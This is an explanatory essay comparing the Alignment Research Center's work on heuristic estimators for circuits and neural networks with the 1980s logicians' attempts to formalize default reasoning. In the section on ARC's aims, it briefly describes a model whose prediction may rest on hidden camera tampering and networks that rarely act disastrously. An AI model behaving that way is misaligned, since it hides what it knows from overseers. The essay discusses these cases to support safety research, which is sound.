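# Why formalizing explanations of computations might succeed where formalizing commonsense inference failed

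## What would it mean to formalize an explanation of a computation?

Defeasible inference is reasoning whose conclusions are reasonable given current information but may be withdrawn when more arrives. For example, someone who hears that a letter was mailed on Monday might conclude that it will arrive by Thursday, then drop that conclusion after learning of a postal strike. From the 1970s on, logicians in artificial intelligence tried to write exact rules for such everyday inferences, including default rules (if A holds and nothing known contradicts B, conclude B), but no general system won acceptance.

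The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning AI systems with human interests, is now attempting something similar for computations. Its researchers want an algorithm that takes a circuit or neural network and an explanation of its structure, and deduces a best guess about its behaviour, such as how often the circuit outputs 1 or how often the network does something disastrous. This guess is defeasible too, since a further explanation may overturn it.

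Four differences might let the second attempt succeed where the earlier one failed. First, estimating a computation's output means estimating a definite number, whereas logicians have no table of correct answers showing which conclusions about the letter were reasonable. Second, anyone can run the computation on random inputs and average the results, and the accuracy of that average is a standard for judging any other method. Third, the explanation need not match human intuition, or even be readable, because only an algorithm has to use it. Fourth, a search process might find explanations, much as training finds a network's weights, so that nobody has to write them by hand. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center, contains all four ideas and restates the organisation's goal as beating random sampling.

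The work was closer to the logicians' project when it began. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked for a formal account of the uncertain arguments that mathematicians already use, which they described as defeasible. Their survey of related work covers random models of the primes, interactive proofs and theories of logical uncertainty, but not the logics of commonsense inference.

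### Guessing at twin primes

The presumption of independence is a rule for estimating the average of a product. If nobody has pointed out any relation between two quantities X and Y, the estimate is the product of their averages: E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. For two events, this means estimating the probability that both happen by multiplying their probabilities. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the rule in nearly this form in 2012. The rule is appealing because someone who has to give an estimate, and knows nothing about how X and Y are related, has no reason to guess higher or lower.

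Their main example concerns twin primes, pairs of primes x and x + 2 such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and x + 2 is prime with about the same probability. If we presume that these two events are independent, the chance that both are prime is about 1/ln²N, which gives about N/ln²N twin prime pairs up to N. This figure grows without limit as N increases, so there ought to be infinitely many pairs.

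The estimate is uncertain for two reasons. One is chance. The method predicts roughly one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four. The other is defeasibility, which means that the two events, x being prime and x + 2 being prime, may be related in a way nobody has noticed. They are related here, because if x is a prime above 2, then x is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. Accounting for this doubles the estimate.

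Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate instead. Both numbers avoid being divisible by 3 only if x leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, which happens 1/3 of the time, whereas independence would give (2/3)² = 4/9. The correction factor is therefore 3/4. The factor is 15/16 for 5, 35/36 for 7, and so on through the primes. Together with the initial factor of 2, all the known corrections multiply the original guess by about 1.32. Number theorists would be astonished to find another large correction, but they cannot rule one out without a proof.

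For the pairs x and x + 1, the same first step again gives an estimate of N/ln²N, and infinitely many prime pairs with probability 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3, and the estimate has to be discarded rather than adjusted. The argument could give probability 1 to a false conclusion because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, the probabilities in such an argument account only for chance, not for the risk of an overlooked relation.

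A failure harder to spot than parity concerns the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions, sparsely distributed, with about three where a and b are below a million. A search finds none, which is only weak evidence of a mistake because the method gives that outcome a probability of about 5%. But an algebraic identity turns any one solution into infinitely many others, so the chances of different solutions are not independent. Closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a small one. There are no small ones, so the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

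The three authors took a random sample of the 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing argument from this presumption for more than 75% of the conjectures. They rightly warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments with no formal standard to stop them from accepting a bad one. The project's main aim is to supply that standard.

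### From proof checkers to estimators

Mathematicians have a formal standard for proofs. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof. It returns "true" or "false" if the proof is valid, and no verdict otherwise, so one valid proof is enough to establish whether the statement is true.

A heuristic estimator takes an expression X for some number and a set of heuristic arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess at the number, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). It has to return a guess even when the set is empty. It takes a set because no single argument is final. If Alice points out a reason to think a number is high and Bob points out a reason to think it is low, the estimator must return one guess that reflects both.

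A program can fit this description and still be useless. Christiano and colleagues describe an estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and answers with the midpoint. Let A and B be two bits with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything about them. The best provable bounds on the product AB are then 0 and 1, so the estimate is 1/2. The estimates for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also 1/2. Exactly one of these four products equals 1, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

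To rule out behaviour like this, the paper asks for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear: the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- The estimator respects proofs. If X ≥ 0 has a proof, there is a matching heuristic argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments accompany it.
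- An argument irrelevant to X does not change the estimate of X.
- Repeating arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
- If the arguments give no reason to think X and Y related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The 2022 paper identifies no estimator with all six properties. Two of the properties are also not yet formal, since the paper does not define when an argument is irrelevant or what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related. A default rule has a similar condition ("nothing known contradicts B"), but logic defines contradiction. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds more candidate properties. One of them, iterated estimation, requires an estimator's current estimate to equal its estimate of what it will output after reading more arguments, so it cannot predict which way its next revision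 will go.

A perfectly coherent estimator could still ignore every good argument, so Christiano and colleagues also propose a test. Each test case consists of a quantity, a number, and an informal argument that the quantity is close to that number. The estimator passes a case if someone can formalize the argument so that the estimate is close to the number and stays close even when an adversary adds misleading arguments. Because a programmer could build the answers to a fixed list of cases into the estimator, the researchers planned to keep a large private set for testing. People still judge which arguments an estimator ought to accept, much as they judged which conclusions the logicians' systems ought to reach. The 2025 goal replaces that judgement with measured accuracy.

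### Two small circuits

Number theory is an awkward setting for testing estimators, and the 2022 paper suggests boolean circuits as a simpler one. A boolean circuit computes one output bit from several input bits using gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The quantity to estimate is the fraction of possible inputs that give an output of 1.

The crudest method, mean propagation, assumes that the inputs to each gate are independent. It gives each input bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1 and then works through the gates in order, computing the probability that each one outputs 1. If the bits entering a gate have probabilities p and q of being 1, this is pq for an AND gate and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) for an OR gate. For an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, it is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. A NOT gate turns p into 1 − p.

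In the circuit "z AND NOT z", the method assigns 1/2 to z, 1/2 to NOT z, and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to the AND gate. The true answer is 0, since z and NOT z are never both 1. For "z AND z" the method also gives 1/4, but the true answer is 1/2. The estimate is too high in the first case and too low in the second, both times because the method treats the gate's two inputs as independent when they are related.

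The worked example of Christiano and colleagues has three input bits. Mean propagation gives an estimate of 30/64 for the output, but the circuit outputs 1 on only two of the eight possible inputs, or 1/4 of them. The following circuit gives these figures. Let x be z₁ XOR z₃. One AND gate combines x with (z₁ OR z₂), another combines x with (z₂ OR z₃), and the output is the XOR of the two AND gates. Mean propagation gives 1/2 for x, 3/4 for each OR gate and 3/8 for each AND gate, and therefore (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64 for the output.

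The estimate of 0.47 ignores the fact that both AND gates depend on x. Suppose someone supplies this fact as an argument. When x is 0, both AND gates are 0 and so is the output. When x is 1, the output is the XOR of the two OR gates, and treating those as independent gives 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. Since x is 1 half the time, the estimate drops to 3/16, or about 0.19, which is closer to the truth but too low.

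A second argument corrects the estimate. When x is 1, exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1, so the two OR gates differ precisely when z₂ is 0. This happens half the time, so the estimate becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is exact. Each argument accounts for a piece of structure, and we presume independence wherever no argument has yet identified any.

With only eight possible inputs, it would be quicker to try them all. The hard part is finding a general rule that makes such estimates for large circuits, using arguments that specify which relations the estimator should track. The best general attempt in the 2022 paper is cumulant propagation, which its inventors called inadequate. It does track chosen correlations, but it can return impossible answers, such as a negative average for the square of a real number.

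### What ARC wants it for, and where the work stands

A neural network is also a computation built from simple steps, though a vastly larger one. At present, developers judge a network mostly by running it on examples. Christiano and colleagues name two things that this approach handles badly, one of which is rare failure. A developer who tests a system on a million inputs learns almost nothing about a disaster that occurs once in a trillion inputs, whereas an estimate deduced from the system's structure doesn't require observing the disaster first.

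The other is latent knowledge, information that a model uses but that does not appear in its output. Suppose a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling person. The prediction could be based on information that a smiling person will be in the room or that someone will tamper with the camera, and it would look the same either way. An explanation of why the model made the prediction could distinguish the two cases.

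Jenner (2022), in *ARC paper*, places heuristic arguments between interpretability research, which usually aims at human understanding, and formal verification, which demands certainty. A machine could check heuristic arguments without a person having to follow them, and they might be much easier to find than proofs. The 2022 paper itself acknowledges that neither application would be straightforward even with a good estimator.

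Progress on the two aims has been uneven. An early post, the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, divided the latent-knowledge plan into three steps: formalize heuristic arguments, find sufficiently specific explanations of what a model does, and check whether a particular output arose for the reason the explanation gives. It predicted significant progress on the first and third steps within six months. By 2026 the third was mostly on hold. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody had managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

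ARC's research now focuses on rare failures. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, returned as its executive director in 2026, and Jacob Hilton remained vice-president of research. In September the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano would join its board. ARC plans to watch a network during training, record structure as it forms, and pass that structure as advice to an estimator. The estimator would then calculate a probability of catastrophic behaviour, and further training would lower that estimate.

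The estimates have to be mechanistic, meaning that the algorithm deduces them from the computation's structure rather than inferring them from a sample of its outputs. ARC's researchers don't formally define the term. Their guiding conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that given a suitable short explanation, such estimates can always do at least as well as random sampling for the same computing time.

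The part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) plan most relevant to formalizing explanations is also the least developed. ARC has an estimator that beats sampling on average for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with randomly chosen weights. A trained network's weights are not random, so the estimator must be given information about their structure. The overview of ARC's work says that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". David Matolcsi, who spent a little over a year at ARC as a theoretical researcher, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* the central difficulties he sees and why he stopped believing in the programme.

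## Why did formal theories of commonsense inference fall short?

Whether the four differences help ARC depends on why the logicians fell short. They had at least five problems. Their logics often supported several incompatible sets of conclusions, the logicians had conflicting intuitions about which conclusions were right, and there was no simple rival method that could expose a poor system by outperforming it. People also had to write down all the knowledge by hand, and the reasoning took a lot of computation.

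Philosophers were writing about defeasible reasoning by the 1950s, although most looked only casually at its logical structure, according to John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*. AI researchers rediscovered the idea around 1980 without knowing that literature. They came to it through the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an event leaves unchanged. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of John, who wakes up and then eats breakfast. Anyone would assume that he is still awake, but this can't be deduced, because no axiom rules out that breakfast sends people to sleep. A programmer could add an axiom about breakfast and wakefulness, but would then need another for nearly every pair of a fact and an event. It would be much shorter to have one rule that facts stay true unless there is a reason to think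 otherwise.

Ordinary deductive logic cannot accommodate such a rule because it is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes an old conclusion. The logics that appeared around 1980 were nonmonotonic, and Raymond Reiter's default logic is the easiest of them to follow.

### Two defaults about Nixon

In *A logic for default reasoning*, Reiter (1980) wrote default rules in the form α : Mβ / γ, where α is the precondition, β is a sentence that must be consistent with what is known, and γ is the conclusion. Often β and γ are the same sentence.

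A default theory consists of a set W of known facts and a set D of default rules. An extension of the theory is a set of sentences that contains W, contains everything that follows from its own members by deduction, and satisfies every default rule, meaning that if α is in the set and the negation of β is not, then γ is in the set. An extension includes nothing beyond what these conditions require.

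The standard example is the Nixon diamond. W has two facts:

- Quaker(Nixon)
- Republican(Nixon)

D has two rules, one for the typical Quaker and one for the typical Republican:

- Quaker(x) : M Pacifist(x) / Pacifist(x)
- Republican(x) : M ¬Pacifist(x) / ¬Pacifist(x)

Suppose we try the Quaker rule first. Nixon is a Quaker, and nothing in W contradicts his being a pacifist, so we add Pacifist(Nixon). The Republican rule applies only if "Nixon is not a pacifist" is consistent with what we believe. It no longer is, so we can't apply that rule, and we have reached an extension, E₁, in which Nixon is a pacifist. If we start with the Republican rule instead, we add ¬Pacifist(Nixon), which blocks the Quaker rule, and we reach E₂, in which he is not a pacifist. We can't stop at the two original facts, because both rules would still apply. We also can't merge E₁ and E₂, because they contradict each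 other.

Reiter thought of default reasoning as selecting one extension and reasoning inside it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott objected that this is not feasible, since default logic has no way to isolate a single extension. Reiter gave a procedure for checking whether a sentence belongs to at least one extension, but both "Nixon is a pacifist" and its negation pass that test. Hanks and McDermott therefore counted a sentence as a conclusion only if it belongs to every extension. For Nixon, this leaves only the two facts we started with and what follows from them by deduction, such as "Nixon is a pacifist or he is not".

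### When the extra extension is plainly wrong

Hanks and McDermott did not consider the Nixon result a flaw in default logic, because it is hard to imagine what else a logic should conclude from those facts. Multiple extensions are a more serious problem when people agree on the answer and the logic still produces an unwanted extension alongside the intended one.

McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, a draft reply to criticism from Drew McDermott, worked through a small case that Vladimir Lifschitz had found. John McCarthy's own nonmonotonic logic, circumscription, assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. Its minimal models, the situations with no unnecessary abnormality, play the part of extensions. Imagine three blocks on a table and two attempted moves: put A onto B, then put B onto C. Nobody can move a block that has another on top of it, so if the first move succeeds, the second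 fails. McCarthy's axioms are:

- If the first move is not abnormal, it succeeds.
- If the first move succeeds, the second does not.
- If the second move is not abnormal, it succeeds.

The moves cannot both succeed, so at least one must be abnormal. There are two models with only one abnormal move. In the expected model, the first move succeeds and prevents the second. In the other, the first move fails for no reason and the second succeeds.

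McCarthy also explained why the logic can't distinguish the two models. "If the first succeeds, the second does not" is logically equivalent to "they do not both succeed", and swapping the two moves leaves the axioms in that form unchanged. Any method that depends only on which situations satisfy the axioms must therefore treat both models alike. Giving earlier events priority removes the unwanted model, but McCarthy considered this a temporary fix, because people sometimes reason backwards from the present to the past. He had no general way to justify the priorities.

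The best-known case of this kind is the Yale shooting problem, which also concerns the order of events. Hanks and McDermott presented it in 1986 and found the same failure in all three leading nonmonotonic logics, so the failure was not specific to Reiter's notation.

One proposed remedy was to prefer the more specific information. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) suggested this for cases where a system produces two answers and people prefer one. For example, if birds fly and penguins don't, the rule about penguins should override the rule about birds when the bird is a penguin. But this doesn't resolve the Nixon case, because neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subclass of the other. Even where specificity seemed relevant, researchers could not agree on how to apply it.

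### Clyde the elephant and George the chaplain

The disagreement was sharpest over inheritance networks, diagrams in which individuals and classes take on the properties of the classes above them unless there is an exception. In one such network, elephants are grey, royal elephants are elephants, and royal elephants are not grey. Everyone agrees that if Clyde is a royal elephant, he is not grey.

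Suppose that Clyde is also an African elephant. Erik Sandewall argued that Clyde is still clearly not grey. African elephants are grey only because they are elephants, and the information about royal elephants overrides that. An earlier system by David Touretzky treated the case as ambiguous and gave two extensions.

In *A Clash of Intuitions*, Touretzky, Horty and Thomason (1987) answered Sandewall by keeping his network and changing its labels. In their version, men typically drink beer, but chaplains typically don't. Chaplains and marines are all men, and George is both a chaplain and a marine. Sandewall's rule implies that George doesn't drink beer, but Touretzky and his colleagues were much less sure of this than they were about Clyde, because marines might drink far more than other men.

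If one intuition is right about Clyde and another about George, no rule that considers only the shape of the network can satisfy both. One could reply that the second network lacks a direct link from marines to beer drinking, as Touretzky and his co-authors note, but then whoever draws the diagram is making the judgement instead of the logic. They also observe that the most relevant missing information is how common beer drinking is among marines, a statistic the network cannot represent. Such concerns helped move many researchers towards Bayesian networks, which use probabilities.

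Researchers also disagreed about how cautious a system should be. A sceptical system draws no conclusion where the evidence conflicts, whereas a credulous one generates all the extensions. Some sceptical systems are more cautious than others. Suppose that pacifists are typically anti-military, football fans typically are not, and Nixon is a football fan as well as a Quaker and a Republican. One sceptical system draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. It therefore has no argument that he is anti-military, and it concludes that he is not, since he is a football fan. A more cautious system would draw no conclusion about whether he is anti-military, because he might be a pacifist.

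Touretzky and colleagues catalogued four such clashes. They considered the competing systems equally sound and thought there might be "no single 'best' approach". This is strong evidence because the three had built some of the competing systems themselves.

### Nothing to lose to

Sandewall had suggested collecting problematic networks in a catalogue and comparing how different systems handle them. A catalogue shows where two systems disagree, but it can't show which is right about George, because the only standard is what people think of the story.

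Researchers could reject a system that gave the wrong answer in a case where everyone agreed on the right one. Early programs preferred the conclusion at the end of the shortest path through the network. Adding a true but redundant link from Clyde straight to "elephant" made them give the wrong answer, and for Nixon they either picked an answer arbitrarily or reported both. But the field had no easily applied general method, with a measurable error rate, that every new proposal had to beat on a large set of problems.

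This kind of absence is hard to document, but the state of testing in 1986 supports the diagnosis. Hanks and McDermott reported that logicians mostly studied the technical details of their systems and ignored practical problems. People working on practical problems, such as understanding stories, used default rules informally and hoped that the logic would eventually justify them. Researchers had long assumed that nonmonotonic logic would solve the frame problem, but when Hanks and McDermott wrote out the axioms for a simple case, the conclusions were much weaker than they had intended.

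### Writing down what everyone knows

Even a perfect logic would have needed knowledge to reason from. In 1978 Patrick Hayes circulated a manifesto for "naive physics". *A critique of pure reason* (McDermott, 1987) describes it as a call for an all-out effort to formalize commonsense knowledge in first-order logic. The approach was attractive because researchers could study the knowledge without first building a program to use it.

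The largest attempt to write down common sense was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His staff entered facts and rules by hand, and the collection grew to millions over the decades. Cyc's designers gave up on making the whole collection consistent and divided it into contexts, each with its own assumptions. Cyc had some commercial uses but did not give computers general common sense.

In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) explain part of the difficulty from their experience with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. Much of the knowledge such a program needs is missing from textbooks because experts find it too obvious to write down. Bobrow and Stefik found this knowledge by building a program, letting the expert use it, and looking at where it behaved stupidly. They thought that writing everything down first, without testing it in use, was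 a retreat from the scientific method. They also rejected the hope that new facts could simply be added to the old ones, because they thought somebody has to know where each fact belongs.

Large language models have since learned a good deal of common sense from text, so writing it out by hand as axioms seems less necessary than it did in the 1980s. But this does not settle which conclusions a set of default rules supports.

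### The cost of checking for contradictions

Default rules are also hard to apply. Before using one, a reasoner must check that nothing it believes contradicts β. In first-order logic, which allows statements about all members of a class, no algorithm can decide this in every case.

Propositional logic, where each sentence is built from a finite list of true-or-false statements, avoids that obstacle. A program can try every combination of truth values, though the number of combinations doubles with each added statement. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that default reasoning is harder than ordinary inference even in propositional logic. An ordinary conclusion must be true in every combination that makes the premises true, while a default conclusion must belong to every extension, and confirming that something is an extension already requires ordinary inference. Gottlob's problem is complete for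 the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above ordinary propositional inference. Unless some widely held beliefs about complexity are wrong, even a machine that answered every ordinary propositional question instantly would have no efficient method for all default theories.

The number of extensions can also grow exponentially. Twenty people in Nixon's position, each independently a pacifist or not, give 2²⁰ extensions, more than a million.

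These are worst cases, however, and they were probably a smaller problem than the clash of intuitions. A program can find both extensions of the Nixon diamond, but even unlimited computing speed wouldn't help it choose between them. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, argued that much of the computational trouble came from a bad formulation. He treated defaults as preferences for making particular assumptions, and argued that in this form they are "eminently computable".

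### McDermott changes his mind

Drew McDermott had helped to invent nonmonotonic logic, so his 1987 critique was also a recantation. The journal *Computational Intelligence* published it with 26 commentaries and his response, according to the contents list in *From the journals* in The Knowledge Engineering Review.

McDermott began with the case for what he called logicism. The argument was that intelligent programs need a lot of knowledge, which has to be represented in them somehow, so researchers should write it down before writing the programs. They should use a notation with a clear meaning, which in practice meant logic. This plan works only if much of reasoning is deduction, since otherwise knowing what follows from the axioms is little help in deciding what a program should conclude. McDermott had come to think that much less of reasoning is deduction than the plan requires. For example,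 someone who sees an empty soda cup and works out how it became empty is guessing at the cause rather than deducing it.

McDermott considered six defences of logicism and found them all inadequate. One was that a second theory, a metatheory, could direct how the program uses its knowledge. He replied that there is nothing to say about this idea in general and too much to say about any particular case. He argued that if the metatheory can do anything at all, its designers might as well admit that they are programming. Another defence was that nonmonotonic logic captures the inferences that deduction misses, which he no longer believed.

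Among the commentators, Bobrow and Stefik thought McDermott's criticism did not go far enough. They argued that logic can show that a line of reasoning is sound but doesn't help find it or choose between alternatives, so they wanted more work on search guided by knowledge. Doyle largely accepted the criticism but thought McDermott gave up too much. He still wanted researchers to specify a program's knowledge before building it, as long as they included its preferences and plans as well as its beliefs.

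Carl Hewitt (1986) argued in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, a draft of his commentary, that the deeper problem was that knowledge from many sources conflicts, while the six defences addressed only what deduction leaves out. One small theory of a nuclear plant may imply that it is safe on a given day, and another that it is not. Deduction works well inside each theory but can't settle the dispute between them. Hewitt thought people had to do that through debate and negotiation. Lawrence Birnbaum (1991) later noted in *Rigor mortis* that, on the logicians' account of meaning, a single inconsistency leaves a whole body of beliefs with no model, and so makes it as meaningless as gibberish.

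McCarthy remained optimistic in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), pointing out that formal nonmonotonic reasoning was less than ten years old and that his group had already produced two new formalisms that solved the shooting problem. He expected McDermott to find more problems and the logicists to keep working on them. His optimism about individual puzzles was reasonable, since the shooting problem had taken only a few months to solve. But he conceded, in agreement with McDermott, that nobody had succeeded in writing down what people know independently of how it is used, because nobody had a sufficiently general formalism.

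### Narrower successes

Nobody produced that general formalism, a theory that determines which conclusions are reasonable given any collection of everyday facts and defaults, in a form that most researchers accept. Davis and Marcus's 2015 review, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, calls overall progress "frustratingly slow" but describes four areas where it was substantial.

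The same research led to a practical success, answer set programming, which is a way of solving search problems by describing what counts as a solution. It grew out of Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz's 1988 work on logic programs with rules such as "conclude p if q holds and there is no way to derive r". Such a rule corresponds closely to one of Reiter's defaults, and the answer sets of a program correspond to extensions. Engineers now use the method for tasks such as scheduling and product configuration.

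Having several extensions is acceptable in these applications. If a school describes its rooms, teachers and constraints, each answer set is a workable timetable, and the school can use any of them or ask for the best by some stated measure. The program's author has specified exactly what counts as a solution, so nobody has to decide by intuition which answer set is reasonable. Modern solvers can also solve many large problems, even though the worst cases are hard.

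Sandewall took another route in his 1994 book *Features and Fluents*, about reasoning about actions and change. He first defined mathematically the kinds of worlds he was considering and which conclusions were correct in them. He then identified the classes of problems for which each of several existing logics gives exactly those conclusions. This replaced argument over individual stories with theorems about where a method works. The theorems apply only to worlds that fit his definitions, and someone still has to judge whether an everyday situation does.

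## Does a fixed numerical target settle which explanation is right?

Sandewall had to define a class of worlds before he could prove which conclusions were correct in them. A neural network's weights and a distribution of inputs already determine its average output, a single number. Two researchers with opposite intuitions about the network will get the same average if both calculate correctly. A real chaplain like George would also either drink beer or not, but the logicians asked what to conclude without knowing which, and they could not answer that by measuring anything.

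Someone still has to choose the input distribution, and the average depends on that choice. ReLU, a function used in many neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Its average is 1/2 if the input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, but about 0.399 if the input is standard normal. Choosing a distribution is easy for a test problem but harder for a network that classifies photographs of animals. In a 2025 post, the Alignment Research Center suggests putting an image generator in front of such a classifier, so that the input to the whole computation is random noise. The average is then taken over the generator's pictures, and it applies to real photographs only to the extent that the pictures resemble them.

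### Finding the number

For a small circuit, we can try every input. The three-bit circuit from earlier outputs 1 on two of its eight inputs, so its average is exactly 1/4. Each extra input bit doubles the number of inputs to try, so a circuit with 100 input bits has about 10³⁰.

Some small networks have an exact formula. If x is standard normal, negative values of x contribute nothing to the average of ReLU(x), so

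E[ReLU(x)] = (1/√(2π)) ∫₀^∞ x e^(−x²/2) dx = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The integral equals 1 because −e^(−x²/2) is an antiderivative of x e^(−x²/2), and it rises from −1 at x = 0 towards 0.

The same formula works for a network with one hidden layer. A weighted sum of independent standard normal inputs is also normal, and its standard deviation σ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The average of its ReLU is therefore σ/√(2π). For example, in the network 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(3x + 4y), the second term has σ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the average output is (2 − 5)/√(2π), or about −1.197. The two terms are correlated because both depend on x, but this doesn't affect the average of their difference. The correlation does matter if a second layer applies ReLU to the result, which is no longer normally distributed. With more layers, exact formulas soon become unmanageable.

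For larger networks, researchers estimate the reference values from a very large sample. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to estimate the average outputs of networks with random weights. According to AIcrowd's *How Ground Truth Is Generated*, the organisers get the reference values by running each network on a billion random inputs. The expected squared error of such an average is the variance of the output divided by the number of samples, here about 0.18/10⁹, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Covariance propagation, which treats each layer's values as jointly normal, has a squared error of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, more than 100,000 times larger. Errors in the reference values therefore hardly affect the scores.

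### Numbers that came from arguments

Each case in the 2022 test of heuristic estimators also included a number, but it came from the informal argument rather than from a measurement. One of the paper's examples is whether any 256-bit input makes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 output bits, output all zeros. If we presume that the output bits are fair and independent, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of doing so. If we also treat the 2²⁵⁶ inputs as independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶), which is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

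The true answer is yes or no, but there are too many inputs for anyone to search through to find out which. An estimator that reproduces the argument returns 63%, and we have no measurement showing that this is a better answer than 50%.

The test also had to exclude bad arguments. Christiano and colleagues had no way to define these, so they used experts' surprise as a guide. If a large revision to an estimate would surprise number theorists or cryptographers, an argument that produces one is probably spurious. This is a sensible working rule, but people's intuitions still determine which numbers count as correct and which revisions count as surprising.

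A measured number can show that an explanation is incomplete even when everyone finds it convincing. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano imagines someone who expects a search algorithm to succeed 1% of the time and finds that it succeeds 99% of the time. He argues that in nearly every such case, people have eventually understood the computation well enough for their deductions to roughly match the experiment. Machine learning is the exception. He can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but he can't deduce the rate from how the model works.

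### Networks with a few hundred weights

Researchers can't yet do this for much smaller trained networks either. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four families of simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Each is a recurrent network, which reads the numbers one at a time, updates a few hidden neurons after each, and then gives every position a score. ARC aims to deduce how often the correct position gets the highest score when the inputs are standard normal.

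| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Measured accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | complete |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less complete |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

ARC's researchers built a perfect version of the smallest network by hand, and the network is easiest to understand through that version. Suppose the sequence is 3, 5. After reading 3, the two neurons hold ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. When 5 arrives, the first neuron becomes ReLU(−3 + 0 + 5) = 2 and the second becomes ReLU(3 − 0 − 5) = 0. The first position's score is the first neuron minus the second, which is 2, and the second position's score is the negative of that, −2. The network therefore picks the first position, which holds the smaller number. For any pair, the first position's score is the second number minus the first, and the second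 position's score is the first number minus the second.

The trained network does nearly the same thing. ARC's analysis divides the possible pairs of inputs into six regions, and within each region the difference between the scores is a linear function. In four regions the network is always right. In the other two, a pair of coefficients that should be equal differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network gets a thin wedge of inputs wrong. The wedge covers about 1 in 2π × 2,048 of all inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate this closely.

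For the network with 32 parameters, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The network with 432 parameters is too deep for this approach, but they worked out approximately what five of its 16 neurons do. For example, one holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and others depend on the maximum of all the numbers but one. Such maxima are useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network with 22 hidden neurons that is 99% accurate.

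But that is a different network, and the analysis doesn't give a good estimate of the original's 95.3%. Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, and the errors in the approximations add up. Without a number to reproduce, people might have accepted the account of the five neurons as an explanation. ARC has posed the network as an open challenge and would consider an estimate that matches sampling to be a major breakthrough.

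### When nobody can measure the target

Even for circuits, the exact average is often too hard to compute. It equals the fraction of possible inputs that give an output of 1. Counting those inputs is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so computer scientists don't expect an efficient method that works for every circuit.

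Sampling avoids this difficulty when a rough answer is enough, because its accuracy depends on the number of samples, not the number of possible inputs. It fails for very small probabilities. Christiano and colleagues point out that it would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples to distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹².

This is a serious limit, since ARC most wants to estimate the probabilities of rare disasters. Each probability is a definite number, but researchers may have no way to check an estimate against it. They would have to test their method on events common enough to measure, or on networks small enough to solve exactly, and then argue that its accuracy carries over.

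### One number, several reasons

Knowing a number exactly may not be enough to determine which explanation of it is right. The Alignment Research Center's post describes a circuit with 100 input bits for which mean propagation gives an average of 0.5, although the true average is about 0.49. One possible reason for the difference is that different gates reuse the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. Another is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations.

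Two mistakes can also cancel. Mean propagation gives 1/4 for both "z AND z" and "z AND NOT z", whose true averages are 1/2 and 0. If a computation adds the two outputs, the estimate for the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which is exactly right even though both of the estimates it adds are wrong.

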